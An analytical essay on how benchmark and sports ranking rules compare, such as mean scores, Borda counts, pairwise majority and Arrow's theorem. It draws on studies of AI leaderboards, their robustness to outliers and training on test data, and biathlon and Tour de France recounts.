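*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 72 ranking methods, including voting rules, Bradley-Terry ratings and Rasch models. It tested 20 reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Each model tried every problem in four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems 80 times. The study compared each method's ranking with the order by average accuracy over all 80 trials.

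Most methods came very close to the reference order. The average Kendall correlation with it was between 0.93 and 0.95 on each test, or about four to six reversed pairs out of 190. Between 19 and 34 methods, depending on the test, reproduced the order exactly.

Most of the exceptions were rules designed to reward something else. They included methods that give extra credit for hard problems, versions of Nanson's elimination rule, and minimax, which ranks each competitor by its worst head-to-head defeat. The lowest correlations were between 0.68 and 0.79, which corresponds to roughly 20 to 30 reversed pairs.

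Some of this agreement is mathematically guaranteed, because every answer was either right or wrong, and in that case a Borda count with half points for ties always gives the same order as accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about tests with wider ranges of scores, such as profits or running times. Agreement with average accuracy also does not prove that a rule is better, because the researchers chose accuracy as the reference.

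The same data show how much luck affects a ranking. When Hariri and colleagues used only one of the 80 trials, even the best method on each test had an average correlation of 0.78 to 0.86 with the reference. That is about 13 to 21 reversed pairs, several times as many as a typical change of rule causes when all the trials are available. A leaderboard that runs each problem once would probably improve its ranking more by adding runs than by changing its rule.

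A method can also rank systems consistently but in a different order from accuracy. With all four tests pooled, one version of Nanson's rule was the most consistent method, with a correlation of 0.89 between its rankings from one trial and its rankings from 80. Its single-trial rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy order, compared with 0.87 for single-trial rankings by accuracy.

### When the rules disagree

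Colombo and colleagues found far more disagreement when they compared three procedures on nine datasets of computer-generated text, including summaries, image descriptions, dialogue and translations. The first procedure averaged the scores. The second ranked the systems on every text under every metric and combined all those rankings in a single Borda count. The third ran a Borda count for each metric, then combined the results with another Borda count. On eight of the nine datasets, each procedure put a different system first.

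The correlation between the mean and the two-stage Borda count ranged from 0.01 to 0.52. The correlation between the two Borda procedures was even lower, from −0.08 to 0.28. Grouping the results differently therefore changed the order more than replacing scores with places did. Correlations near zero are surprising for two procedures that start from the same rankings of the same texts, so a peculiarity of these datasets or of the calculation may have contributed.

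Two rules can rank a pair of competitors differently only if each beats the other on at least one event. If A beats B on every event, A has the higher mean and the higher Borda score, and also wins by pairwise majority. On benchmarks such as GLUE, a generally stronger model tends to do better on most tasks, so in many pairs one model wins nearly every task. Metrics for generated text conflict much more often. Some count the words shared with a reference text, others compare meanings, and some of the scores come from human judges. A summary that copies many words from the reference can score well on word overlap but badly with the judges.

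A mean and a count of wins can disagree about two models only when margins differ in size. On tests where answers are only right or wrong, two models may each win hundreds of questions, but every win has the same margin, so the model with more wins also has the higher average. Multilingual-mpnet-base dropped two places on MTEB under the mean because margins differed in size, as C did in the six-event example.

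Ordinal rules can also disagree with each other, since a Condorcet winner may lose the Borda count. A cycle at the top would leave pairwise majority without a clear winner. Gordienko and colleagues looked for such a cycle on two large benchmarks, one with 22 models and 57 school and professional subjects, and one with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. Both had a Condorcet winner, so no cycle affected first place.

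Testing rules on new results can show which is better, while comparing them with each other only shows where the choice matters. Lanctot and colleagues tried such a test in 2023 with an approach they called Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task or game as a voter. They applied it to game-playing programs, language models and human players. In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, their voting methods predicted results better than Elo ratings did. This may be partly because each match produces a full order of finish, which a voting rule can use directly but Elo has to break up into pairs.

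## Does counting places resist outliers and inflated margins?

Enevoldsen and colleagues chose the Borda count for MTEB because they considered it more robust than averaging. Part of that claim follows from the definition of the Borda count. If a competitor wins an event by an hour instead of a second, and nobody changes places, every Borda score stays the same. This holds for any rule that uses only the order of finish, including every positional scoring rule and pairwise majority. Competitors therefore gain nothing by increasing their margin over an opponent they have already beaten, and recording an entire event in the wrong units doesn't change the ranking.

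The guarantee covers only score changes that leave the order of the systems the same. An outlier that changes the order still affects the count, and the effect can be large.

### How far one event can move a competitor

In a field of n, a competitor that goes from last to first on one event gains n − 1 Borda points, which raises its mean win rate over m events by 1/m. This is the most that one event can raise the mean win rate, and the limit is the same for a mean of scores between 0 and 1.

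Under the Borda count, a competitor's jump in the ranking can change its gap to a rival slightly more than its own score. When A jumps from last to first among n competitors, it gains n − 1 points and every rival loses one, so A gains n points on each of them. In a field of 20, that makes the largest possible swing about 5% bigger than A's own gain.

Replacing scores with places adds a cap on one event's influence only if the scores have no cap already, as with profits and running times. Accuracy is already capped because it must fall between 0% and 100%.

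Even with bounded scores, counting places magnifies small gains in the middle of a crowded field and gives no weight to further gains by a model that already leads. Suppose a model's 20 rivals are spread evenly between 60% and 80% on one test. If the model improves from 60% to 80%, its mean score over m tests rises by 0.2/m and its mean win rate by 1/m, five times as much. If it then improves from 80% to 100%, its mean score rises by another 0.2/m, but its win rate doesn't change.

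Colombo and colleagues calculated a Borda ranking of 105 systems on GLUE, in which the top four had 1,430, 1,405, 1,397 and 1,391 points. A single test could move a system by up to 104 points, but only 8 points separated second from third. The third system could have closed that gap by moving up about eight places on one test, which may require only a slightly higher score when dozens of systems have similar scores.

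### How many bad events it takes to reverse two competitors

A Borda score is still an average, even though it averages places instead of scores, so a few extreme places can shift it. Suppose A finishes L places ahead of B on average in the honest events. Somebody then takes control of a share x of all the events, and puts B first and A last in each of those. B overtakes A when

x(n − 1) > (1 − x)L, which means x > L / (L + n − 1)

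For 20 competitors, the attacker needs to control more than these shares of the events:

| A's average lead over B | Borda count | Pairwise majority, if A won every honest event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 5% | 50% |
| 5 places | 21% | 50% |
| 19 places | 50% | 50% |

In a field of 100, an attacker who controls just over 1% of the events can overturn an average lead of one place. Under pairwise majority, the share an attacker needs depends on how consistently A beat B, not on the size of the field. It is 50% if A won every honest event against B, but 17% if A won only 60% of them.

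For a mean of scores between 0 and 1, the formula is x > d/(1 + d), where d is A's average margin over B. The Borda formula has the same form if L is measured as a share of the n − 1 places between first and last. The Borda count therefore resists this kind of attack better than the mean only when A's lead is a larger share of the scale in places than in scores. This is likely when A and B are far apart in the table, because places always span the whole scale and scores rarely do. It is much less certain when they are neighbours.

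Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, study the same weakness with a "breakdown function", which is the smallest share of ballots that an attacker must change to reverse a given share of the pairs in the final ranking. They apply it mainly to the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that disagrees least with the ballots. In one example with four competitors, changing less than 5% of the ballots could reverse more than half of the pairs.

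A ranking's fragility depends heavily on how much the ballots agree. Goibert and colleagues found that a tiny attack could reverse the whole Kemeny ranking when the ballots were almost random, but only a large attack had any effect when nearly all of them gave the same order. When the ballots were concentrated on two orders that differed in one pair of neighbours, a small attack could decide that pair. No rule was the most robust in every respect. Goibert and colleagues recommend declaring similar competitors tied, which leaves an attacker fewer close pairs to reverse.

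Another remedy is to sort competitors by average place, as the Borda count does, but to use a robust estimate instead of the plain average. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, propose an algorithm that does this. They warn that a single outlying ballot can usually distort rules that look for the most probable true ranking, such as the Kemeny rule. Their algorithm starts with a rough ranking, works out how much honest ballots should vary around it, and uses this to limit the influence of corrupted ballots. It then repeats the process with the improved ranking.

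As long as fewer than 10% of ballots are corrupted, the error of this method depends on the corrupted share and not on the number of competitors. But the guarantee assumes that the honest ballots are independent, noisy copies of one true order. It also requires on the order of (n/ε)² ballots, where n is the number of competitors and ε is the corrupted share. For 20 competitors and 5% corruption, that is 160,000 ballots before further factors. A benchmark with a few dozen tasks has far fewer, although an evaluator who treats every test question as a ballot might get closer.

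### A simulation with reversed tasks

Colombo and colleagues tested robustness on simulated scores for 20 systems, numbered from worst to best, on 20 tasks with 20 test items each. They drew each system's score on an item from a distribution centred on φ times the system's number, with φ between 0 and 1. All the systems are equally good at φ = 0, while at φ = 1 each system beats the one numbered just below it on about 73% of the items.

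They then corrupted some tasks by centring each system's scores on minus its number, which reverses the true order. The error is the share of pairs that the final ranking puts in the wrong order. The table gives the number of corrupted tasks at which each procedure's error passed 0.75, for three settings of φ.

| Procedure | Corrupted tasks, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 2, 3 or 5 |
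| One-level Borda count (all items at once) | 5, 7 or 10 |
| Two-level Borda count (within tasks, then across them) | 10, 11 or 11 |

The mean does badly here, but the design of the test is responsible for much of that. On an honest task, the centres for the best and worst systems are 19φ apart. On a corrupted task they are 19 apart, so corrupted tasks have a wider spread whenever φ is below 1. With c corrupted tasks, the expected order of the means reverses when

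c > (20 − c)φ

If the spreads were equal, this would take 11 tasks, about as many as the two-level Borda count withstood. The formula gives 5 tasks when the corrupted tasks are 3 to 4 times as widely spread as the honest ones, 3 tasks when they are 6 to 9 times as wide, and 2 tasks when they are 9 to 19 times as wide.

When an evaluator averages metrics with different units, a broken task with huge margins can distort the result, and the simulation shows that counting places protects against this. It doesn't show that places are safer than properly scaled scores, because Colombo and colleagues compared places with a mean of unscaled scores. If they had first rescaled every task to the same range, the mean would probably have stayed reliable until nearly half of the tasks were corrupt.

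The one-level Borda count did worse than the two-level version because corrupted tasks were also more consistent than honest ones. At φ = 0.1, the better of two neighbours wins only about 52% of the items on an honest task, while the worse one wins 73% on a corrupted task. Converting scores to places removes the difference in margins but not the difference in consistency, so each corrupted task still has more effect than an honest one. The two-level version first combines the 20 items in each task, which averages out much of the luck, and then gives each task's ranking equal weight.

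Even the two-level result of 10 or 11 tasks isn't a general guarantee, because the corrupted tasks reversed the entire order, which is an inefficient way to attack one competitor. Somebody who only wanted to swap two neighbours in the ranking could put the lower one first and the higher one last, and would need to corrupt far fewer tasks.

In a second test, Colombo and colleagues multiplied the scores on one task by a constant. The rankings by place didn't change, but the error of the ranking by mean score rose above 90% at a factor of 2, or at a factor of 7 for a larger φ. This would make sense if the rescaled task was a reversed one. A single reversed task outweighs 19 unreversed ones when the factor exceeds 19φ, which is about 2 at φ = 0.1 and about 7 at φ = 0.37. Rescaling an unreversed task can't explain the errors, because the better systems would still have the higher expected scores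 on every task.

### Training on the test as bribery

Deliberate manipulation is a harder test than accidental error, because a cheat can choose which events to corrupt. Gordienko and colleagues study a developer who trains a model on a benchmark's test data. They treat each dataset as a voter and the cheating as shift bribery, voting theorists' term for paying a voter to move one candidate up the ballot while leaving the others in the same order. They assume the bribe is the same however far the model rises, so the developer may as well move it to first place.

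Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that with three or more candidates, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Datasets take the place of voters in a benchmark, and although they have no stake in the result, a developer can change how they rank the models by training on them. Gordienko and colleagues define a benchmark's robustness for a given model as the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to put that model first.

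For the mean, the answer is easy to calculate. Let G₁ be the largest possible gain on any dataset, G₂ the second largest, and so on. If the model's mean is Δ below the leader's on m datasets, the developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ mΔ

Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 on five datasets, for a mean of 0.66, and the leader's mean is 0.80. To match the leader, the model must gain 5 × 0.14 = 0.70 in total. Training on its worst dataset can at most raise its score there from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 0.6. Training on the next worst as well can bring the total gain to 1.1, so two datasets are enough.

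Mean win rate is more complicated because training on a dataset also takes wins away from the rivals that the model passes. In the five-event example, the order was a, b, c three times and b, c, a twice, which gave Borda scores of 7 for b, 6 for a and 2 for c. Suppose c's developer can put c first on any event by training on it.

| | Points c makes up on a | Points c makes up on b |
|---|---|---|
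| Each event with the order a, b, c | 3 | 3 |
| Each event with the order b, c, a | 1 | 2 |
| Total needed to draw level | 4 | 5 |

If c moves to the top of an event with the order a, b, c, it gains two points and a and b lose one each. If the order is b, c, a, it gains one point and only b loses one. The developer needs a set of events that together erase c's deficit against every rival. Moving c to the top of two events with the order a, b, c makes up 6 points on each rival, which is enough.

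Under pairwise majority, the same developer would need three events, because c starts with no wins over b and must beat it on three of the five. The Borda count is therefore not always harder to manipulate than pairwise majority.

### What computational hardness protects

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under the Borda count, and under mean win rate when there are no ties, so no fast method can solve every case unless P equals NP. Goibert and colleagues note that researchers have often treated such results as a guarantee of robustness, even though the problems tend to be easy in practice.

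The protection is very weak for benchmarks of ordinary size. With 24 tasks there are only about 16.8 million possible sets of tasks, so a computer could try them all. Gordienko and colleagues used standard optimisation software instead. They calculated the exact answers for thousands of models and ran all their statistical tests in under two hours on a laptop.

A developer doesn't need to find the cheapest set of datasets either. When every dataset costs the same, a fast algorithm for the Borda count can find a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum size, plus one dataset. Computational hardness makes it difficult to plan the best possible manipulation of a very large benchmark. In practice, a developer is deterred by having to train on many datasets, which costs more and is easier to detect.

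### How many tasks a developer would need

Gordienko and colleagues applied their measure to the two benchmarks they had checked for cycles: MMLU, with HELM's results for 22 models on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), with results for 4,507 models on 24 tasks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. For each model, they found how many tasks were needed to push it into first place. The table gives the median number. The strongest quarter is the quarter of models with the highest mean scores.

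| Models to be pushed into first place | Mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all models | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| MMLU, strongest quarter | 6.5 | 9.5 | 18 | 21 |
| BBH, all models | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| BBH, strongest quarter | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| BBH, strongest quarter, with one model per uploader | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate in every row. For a typical model, the developer would have to train on 78% of the MMLU subjects under mean win rate, compared with 28% under the mean. On BBH the figures are 92% and 54%. Counting test questions instead of subjects, the developer would have to train on 60% of MMLU under mean win rate, 26% under pairwise majority and 16% under the mean.

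Pairwise majority never requires more than half of the tasks, rounded up, because a model that comes first on half of them at least ties with every rival, which Gordienko and colleagues count as enough. That maximum is 29 tasks on MMLU and 12 on BBH, and the typical model needs all of them. Mean win rate can require more because, as under the Borda count, a model can come first on most tasks and still lose, which also makes the leaderboard harder to rig.

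A simple approximation explains most of the difference between the mean and mean win rate:

share of tasks needed ≈ (leader's average − model's average) / (level after training − model's average)

Suppose a typical model averages 45% and the leader 75%. If training on a task raises the model's score there to 100%, its developer needs to train on about 30/55 of the tasks, or 55%, to match the leader. Now suppose the same model has a mean win rate of 50% and the leader 96%. The developer then needs about 46/50 of the tasks, or 92%. These numbers are invented but close to the results for BBH. A leader that beats almost every other model on almost every task has a win rate near 100%, while its accuracy may be far lower.

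Under the mean, the developer can also pick the tasks with the most room for improvement. On MMLU, the median model needed only 57% as many tasks as it would have if every task had offered the model's average gain. On BBH, the figure was 81%.

### The models closest to first place

The medians describe typical models, but the leaderboard is most at risk from models that are already close to the top. Gordienko and colleagues also counted the models that could reach first place with at most five tasks:

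| | Mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (22 models) | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| BBH (4,507 models) | 0.98% | 1.04% | 0.33% | 0.49% |

On MMLU, 5% of the 22 models is about one model, and that one is the leader, which needs no extra training to finish first. So no other model could have reached first place with extra training on five subjects under pairwise majority or mean win rate. Two others could have done so under the mean.

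On BBH, pairwise majority does slightly better than mean win rate, with about 15 models against 22. The uncertainty ranges for the two shares overlap widely, so the difference doesn't establish that pairwise majority is safer near the top. With a limit of ten tasks, mean win rate does better again, with 3.4% of models against 6.2%. Across all of BBH, 34 models needed fewer tasks under mean win rate than under pairwise majority, and 15 needed fewer under mean win rate than under the mean. Switching to mean win rate therefore makes manipulation harder for nearly all models.

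### When training doesn't produce a perfect score

All these results assume that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and never lowers its scores on other tasks. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this is generous to the developer, since leaked test data may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

The assumption also affects the comparison between the rules. If the best honest model gets 60% on a task, a cheating model with a perfect score leads it by 40 points. The mean includes all 40 points, but a win rate is the same whether the lead is 40 points or one. If training in the earlier example raised the model only to the leader's average level, each task would add 30 points of accuracy instead of 55. The developer would then need to train on every task under either rule, so counting places would have no advantage. Real manipulation probably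 falls between these cases, so the large gaps in the table are closer to an upper estimate of what mean win rate adds.

Counting tasks also ignores the size of the gains. A developer might add two points on every task, for instance by practising on similar questions, but be unable to reach 100% on any of them. This adds two points to the model's mean score. If those two points lift the model past a tenth of the field on each task, they add ten points to its mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues suggest limiting the total size of the gains in future work, and the mean could compare much better under such a limit.

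## Why can a third competitor change the order of the other two?

Under the Borda count, adding or removing a third model can make two others swap places in the ranking, even though their own results have not changed.

Suppose a fourth system, D, joins the six-event example with the scores below. This is a different D from the one in the earlier min-max scaling example. Each cell gives the score, then the place, and lower scores are better.

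| Event | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (3rd) | 0.1 (2nd) | 0.0 (1st) | 0.5 (4th) |
| 2 | 5 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) | 3 (1st) | 6 (4th) |
| 3 | 10 (1st) | 13 (2nd) | 15 (4th) | 14 (3rd) |
| 4 | 0.02 (2nd) | 0.01 (1st) | 0.03 (4th) | 0.025 (3rd) |
| 5 | 1.0 (1st) | 2.2 (4th) | 2.0 (3rd) | 1.5 (2nd) |
| 6 | 0.4 (3rd) | 0.3 (2nd) | 0.2 (1st) | 0.5 (4th) |
| Sum of scores | 16.72 | 19.61 | 20.23 | 22.53 |
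| Sum of places without D | 13 | 12 | 11 | – |
| Sum of places with D | 13 | 13 | 14 | 20 |

D comes last on both sums. Adding it changes the order by places from C, B, A to a tie for first between A and B, with C third. The order of A, B and C by total score stays the same, because D's scores don't enter any other system's total.

A newcomer adds one place to a competitor's total for every event on which it beats that competitor. D beats C on three events, B on one and A on none, so the totals rise from 11 to 14, from 12 to 13, and not at all. In general, when Z joins the field, X's lead over Y in Borda points grows by

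(events on which X beats Z) − (events on which Y beats Z)

A third competitor, Z, can reverse the order of X and Y only if X and Y have each beaten the other at least once. If X beats Y in every event, X also beats Z wherever Y does, so adding Z never earns Y more extra points than it earns X.

Methods that keep the margins can still have this problem. Min-max scaling sets its scale from the competitors' lowest and highest scores, and adding this D reverses its ranking from C, B, A to A, B, C. A sum of raw scores, or of scores on a fixed scale, avoids this.

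People can disagree about whether D's influence is a fault. It is a fault under independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of A and C to depend only on how those two compare. But someone who, like Maskin, treats the number of rivals between two competitors as a sign of the margin can reply that D added evidence. D finished between A and C on all three events where A beat C, which raised A's total margin on those events from four places to seven, while C's total margin on the events where it beat A stayed at six. The quality of this evidence depends on the sample of rivals, which on a leaderboard consists of whoever chose to enter.

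### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that ordinal rules can't meet the independence requirement without giving up something else that most people want. Consider a rule that uses only the order of finish on each event and meets three conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, from every possible set of results.
- If A beats B on every event, A ranks above B.
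- The order of A and B depends only on which events A won against B and which B won against A.

With at least three competitors and at least two events, the only rules that meet all three conditions are what Arrow called dictatorships. Under such a rule, whoever finishes ahead on one particular event ranks higher overall, whatever happens on the others.

If there are three events and the rule also treats all events alike and all competitors alike, independence means that the order of two competitors depends only on their head-to-head count. A 2-to-1 win must therefore always put the winner above the loser, always put the winner below the loser, or always leave them tied.

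Suppose first that three events finish in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. If the winner of each pair ranks above the loser, then a ranks above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible. Ranking the winner below the loser gives the same cycle in reverse. A 2–1 result must therefore count as a tie.

Suppose that the events finish a, b, c; b, a, c; and a, c, b. Then a beats b by 2 to 1, and b beats c by 2 to 1. Since a 2-to-1 result has to produce a tie in the ranking, a ties with b and b ties with c, so a must also tie with c. But a beat c on all three events and has to rank above it, so the tie is impossible and no option is left.

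Arrow's full theorem shows that weighting the events unequally doesn't help unless one event alone decides the ranking. Kondratev and colleagues compare this to a season in which every race before the final is a warm-up. They don't find that absurd, but it gives spectators little reason to watch the earlier races. They also note that the result still holds if the organiser wants only a winner, not a full ranking.

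Every other ordinal rule must violate at least one of the conditions. Positional scoring rules violate independence. Pairwise majority satisfies it but doesn't always produce a ranking. In the six-event example, C beats B by 4 to 2, B beats A by 4 to 2, and A and C tie 3 to 3. Adding D changes none of these results, but they don't form a ranking, because if C ranks above B and B ranks above A, C must also rank above A.

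Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI benchmarks that count wins and point out that it doesn't cover averages of scores. Averages are exempt because they use the margins, but using margins brings back the problem of units.

The theorem shows that each rule must fail for some set of results, but not how often or how badly. Kondratev and colleagues cite a proof by Fishburn that, whenever a better place always earns more points, there is a set of results in which removing one competitor reverses the order of all the others. If every order of finish is equally likely, the Borda count is the positional scoring rule most likely to keep the same winner after a randomly chosen competitor drops out. Plurality is the only positional scoring rule that is unaffected by newcomers like D, which A beats on every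 event, because such a newcomer can never take a first place from anybody.

### The biathlete in tenth place

In the winter of 2014/15, the women's pursuit title in biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting, depended on seven races. A win earned 60 points, second place 54, third 48, fourth 43, fifth 40, and so on down to 1 point for fortieth. Kaisa Mäkäräinen of Finland won the title with 348 points, one more than Darya Domracheva of Belarus. Ekaterina Glazyrina of Russia came tenth with 190.

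On 24 April 2018, an anti-doping panel banned Glazyrina for two years for using a prohibited substance, according to the decision on doping.nl. She also lost her results from 2013 onwards. In the second pursuit race of 2014/15 she had come second and Domracheva thirteenth, so Domracheva moved up to twelfth and gained a point. Mäkäräinen gained nothing because she had beaten Glazyrina in all seven races. Both women then had 348 points, and Domracheva won the tie-break with four race wins to two.

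*Domracheva gets Small Crystal Globe as 2014/15 pursuit results revised*, published by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA on 12 March 2019, reported that Domracheva had received the trophy. The report mistakenly traces the extra point to a race at the 2017 World Championships. The International Biathlon Union later decided to give the trophy to both women.

Kondratev and colleagues describe Glazyrina as a measuring stick. Mäkäräinen beat her seven times out of seven and Domracheva six times out of seven, and that difference was Mäkäräinen's whole advantage. One can defend the recount by arguing that a doped athlete is a bad measuring stick and that Domracheva should never have lost a place to her. But Domracheva would have gained the same point if Glazyrina had been clean and had missed the race in which she beat Domracheva.

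Domracheva finished ahead of Mäkäräinen in five of the seven races, so pairwise majority would have put her first both before and after the disqualification.

The same thing happened to Mäkäräinen in the 2013/14 season, this time for the overall World Cup. She had won it by five points from Tora Berger of Norway. After another Russian, Olga Zaitseva, was disqualified from nine competitions, Berger led by four points. The International Biathlon Union (IBU) again gave a trophy to each, explaining that nobody could recreate the circumstances the two would have faced in the last races of the season. A skier who knows she is five points ahead may race differently from one who knows she is four behind, so recalculating the points can't show how the season would have gone without Zaitseva.

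The Tour de France once ranked riders by their finishing places in each stage. In 1909, 150 riders started and 71 were left after the eighth stage. The organisers then removed the dropouts from the earlier stage results, moved the remaining riders up and recalculated the points. They did the same after the thirteenth stage. A rider who had finished behind many of the dropouts gained more from this than one who had beaten them, so a withdrawal could change the order of two riders who were still racing.

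Two riders in the 1912 Tour changed order depending on which other riders were counted. Ottavio Pratesi came nineteenth overall with 304 points, and Jules Deloffre came twenty-first with 320. Both rode without a sponsor, and the organisers also ranked the unsponsored riders separately, counting only their places among themselves. Deloffre won that ranking with 41 points to Pratesi's 42. Both rankings used the same stages and the same method, and differed only in whether they counted the sponsored riders.

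### Accuracy, time and length as voters

The models on an AI leaderboard change far more often than the entries in a sports season. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026; not the paper on rigging benchmarks) looked for such reversals in HELM's results for language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Within each subject, the events are three metrics, which rank the models by accuracy, time taken and answer length. A Borda count then combines the three rankings.

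Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models on high-school world history, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude-3-Opus down one place in the speed ranking and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Claude-3-Opus fell from third overall to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

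With only three events, the order reverses easily because totals are often level or one place apart, so a single lost place can matter. On a benchmark with a hundred tasks, a newcomer would have to beat one of two neighbouring models noticeably more often than the other to reverse their order.

Pairwise majority looks like the obvious repair, since the result between two models can't change when a third arrives. But the results may then go round in a circle, as they did for three models on formal logic:

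| | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues tried different sets of three metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Here, one of the three votes depends on about one extra character per answer, so an evaluator might reasonably drop the length metric before worrying about the cycle.

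The counts of 44 and 51 are subjects in which a search found a problem, so they don't mean that most comparisons go wrong. The study also tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on every subject, for a total of 198,702 cases. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random orders. However, 60 of the 83 sets were random draws of only three to five models, and a leaderboard with dozens of models has many more chances of a cycle.

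### When majority rankings behave

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of results. If the results agree across events in certain ways, pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking and meets the theorem's other conditions. Gordienko and colleagues test three kinds of agreement.

Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be placed in a line, for instance from small to large, so that each metric's ranking peaks at some point on the line and falls with distance from it on either side. With three models, the middle one then never comes last. This rules out a cycle, in which each model comes last on one metric, as in the table above. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and a second version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The second version never came last, and it beat each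 of the others on two of the three metrics.

*Group separability* requires that any set of models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks one whole group above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is higher. With three models, this means that one of them never finishes in the middle, which also rules out a cycle. Both conditions guarantee a ranking only if the number of metrics is odd, since an even number can produce ties.

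Under the third condition, near-consensus, any two metrics can disagree about at most one pair of models. It is the strictest of the three in practice. When efficiency metrics were included, it held on all 57 subjects for only 4% of the combinations of models and metrics.

The choice of metrics makes a large difference. The table gives the share of cases that met each condition with three metrics:

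| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics unsurprisingly agree, since they differ mainly in how strictly they match the text of an answer. Pairwise majority therefore works best when the metrics already agree, which is when an evaluator has the least need for it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and pairwise majority often gives a consistent ranking without them. Of 80 datasets tested from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, only four met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking.

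For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats all the others, which was true of another 21 OpenML datasets. If none does, the evaluator takes the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and chooses from that group by the criterion that matters most, such as accuracy.

Because of that last step, a third competitor can again change the choice between the other two. Suppose A beats B by majority but B is more accurate. With only those two competing, A wins. If C is added, and it loses to B and beats A, all three are on the shortlist. B then wins on accuracy unless C is even more accurate, although A still beats B by majority.

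### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt asked whether a benchmark can cover varied tasks and still give a stable ranking. They measured *diversity* by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. If all the tasks agree, the models' total places are as far apart as they can be, and if the tasks disagree at random, the totals are nearly equal. With n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

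where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total places and the average total. Complete agreement gives 0, and random orders give a value close to 1. In the original six-event example the totals are 13, 12 and 11, so S is 2 and the diversity is 1 − 24/864, or 0.97.

Zhang and Hardt measured *sensitivity* by how far the ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For ordinal benchmarks, that change is adding weaker models. They ranked the top fifth of the models by win rate against one another, then used an optimisation method to search for the set of lower-ranked models that would change that order most if included.

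Extra models have no effect on an average of scores, so cardinal benchmarks needed a different test. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score on the task changes from s to

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that random answers produce. Every margin on that task shrinks by the factor α, and the order on the task stays the same. They then looked for the mix of α values across tasks that would disturb the overall order most, usually allowing α to go as low as 1%. This amounts to asking how much the ranking depends on the weights of the tasks. Dividing event 3 by ten, which changed the winner of the six-event example, has the same effect as setting its α to 0.1.

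Benchmarks with more diverse tasks were more sensitive. Across the cardinal benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. The worst mix reversed 12% of the pairs on SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. The correlation was weaker for the ordinal benchmarks, at 0.61, partly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores. On more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, the extra models could move some model by at least half the length of the list. But some of those lists were very short, because they covered only the top fifth of the models. Several benchmarks had 26 models, so the list had five and half its length was two places.

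The two kinds of sensitivity come from different changes, so we can't use them to judge whether averages or win rates are more stable. Both are also worst cases, because an optimiser picks the newcomers or the weights. The trade-off is partly arithmetic, since a newcomer can't reverse the order of two models if the same one wins on every task. An evaluator could remove all the sensitivity by copying one task many times, but the benchmark would no longer test varied skills.

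### Adding entries on purpose

A newcomer can change the order by accident, but somebody can also enter one deliberately to change it. In the five-event example where b beat a under the Borda count, c is the kind of entry that would work. The order was a, b, c on three events and b, c, a on two, so c always finished directly behind b, as a slightly worse copy of b would. Without c, a wins by 3 events to 2, but adding c makes b win by 7 points to 6. This is because c gave b an extra point on all five events, but gave a point to a only on the three events that a won.

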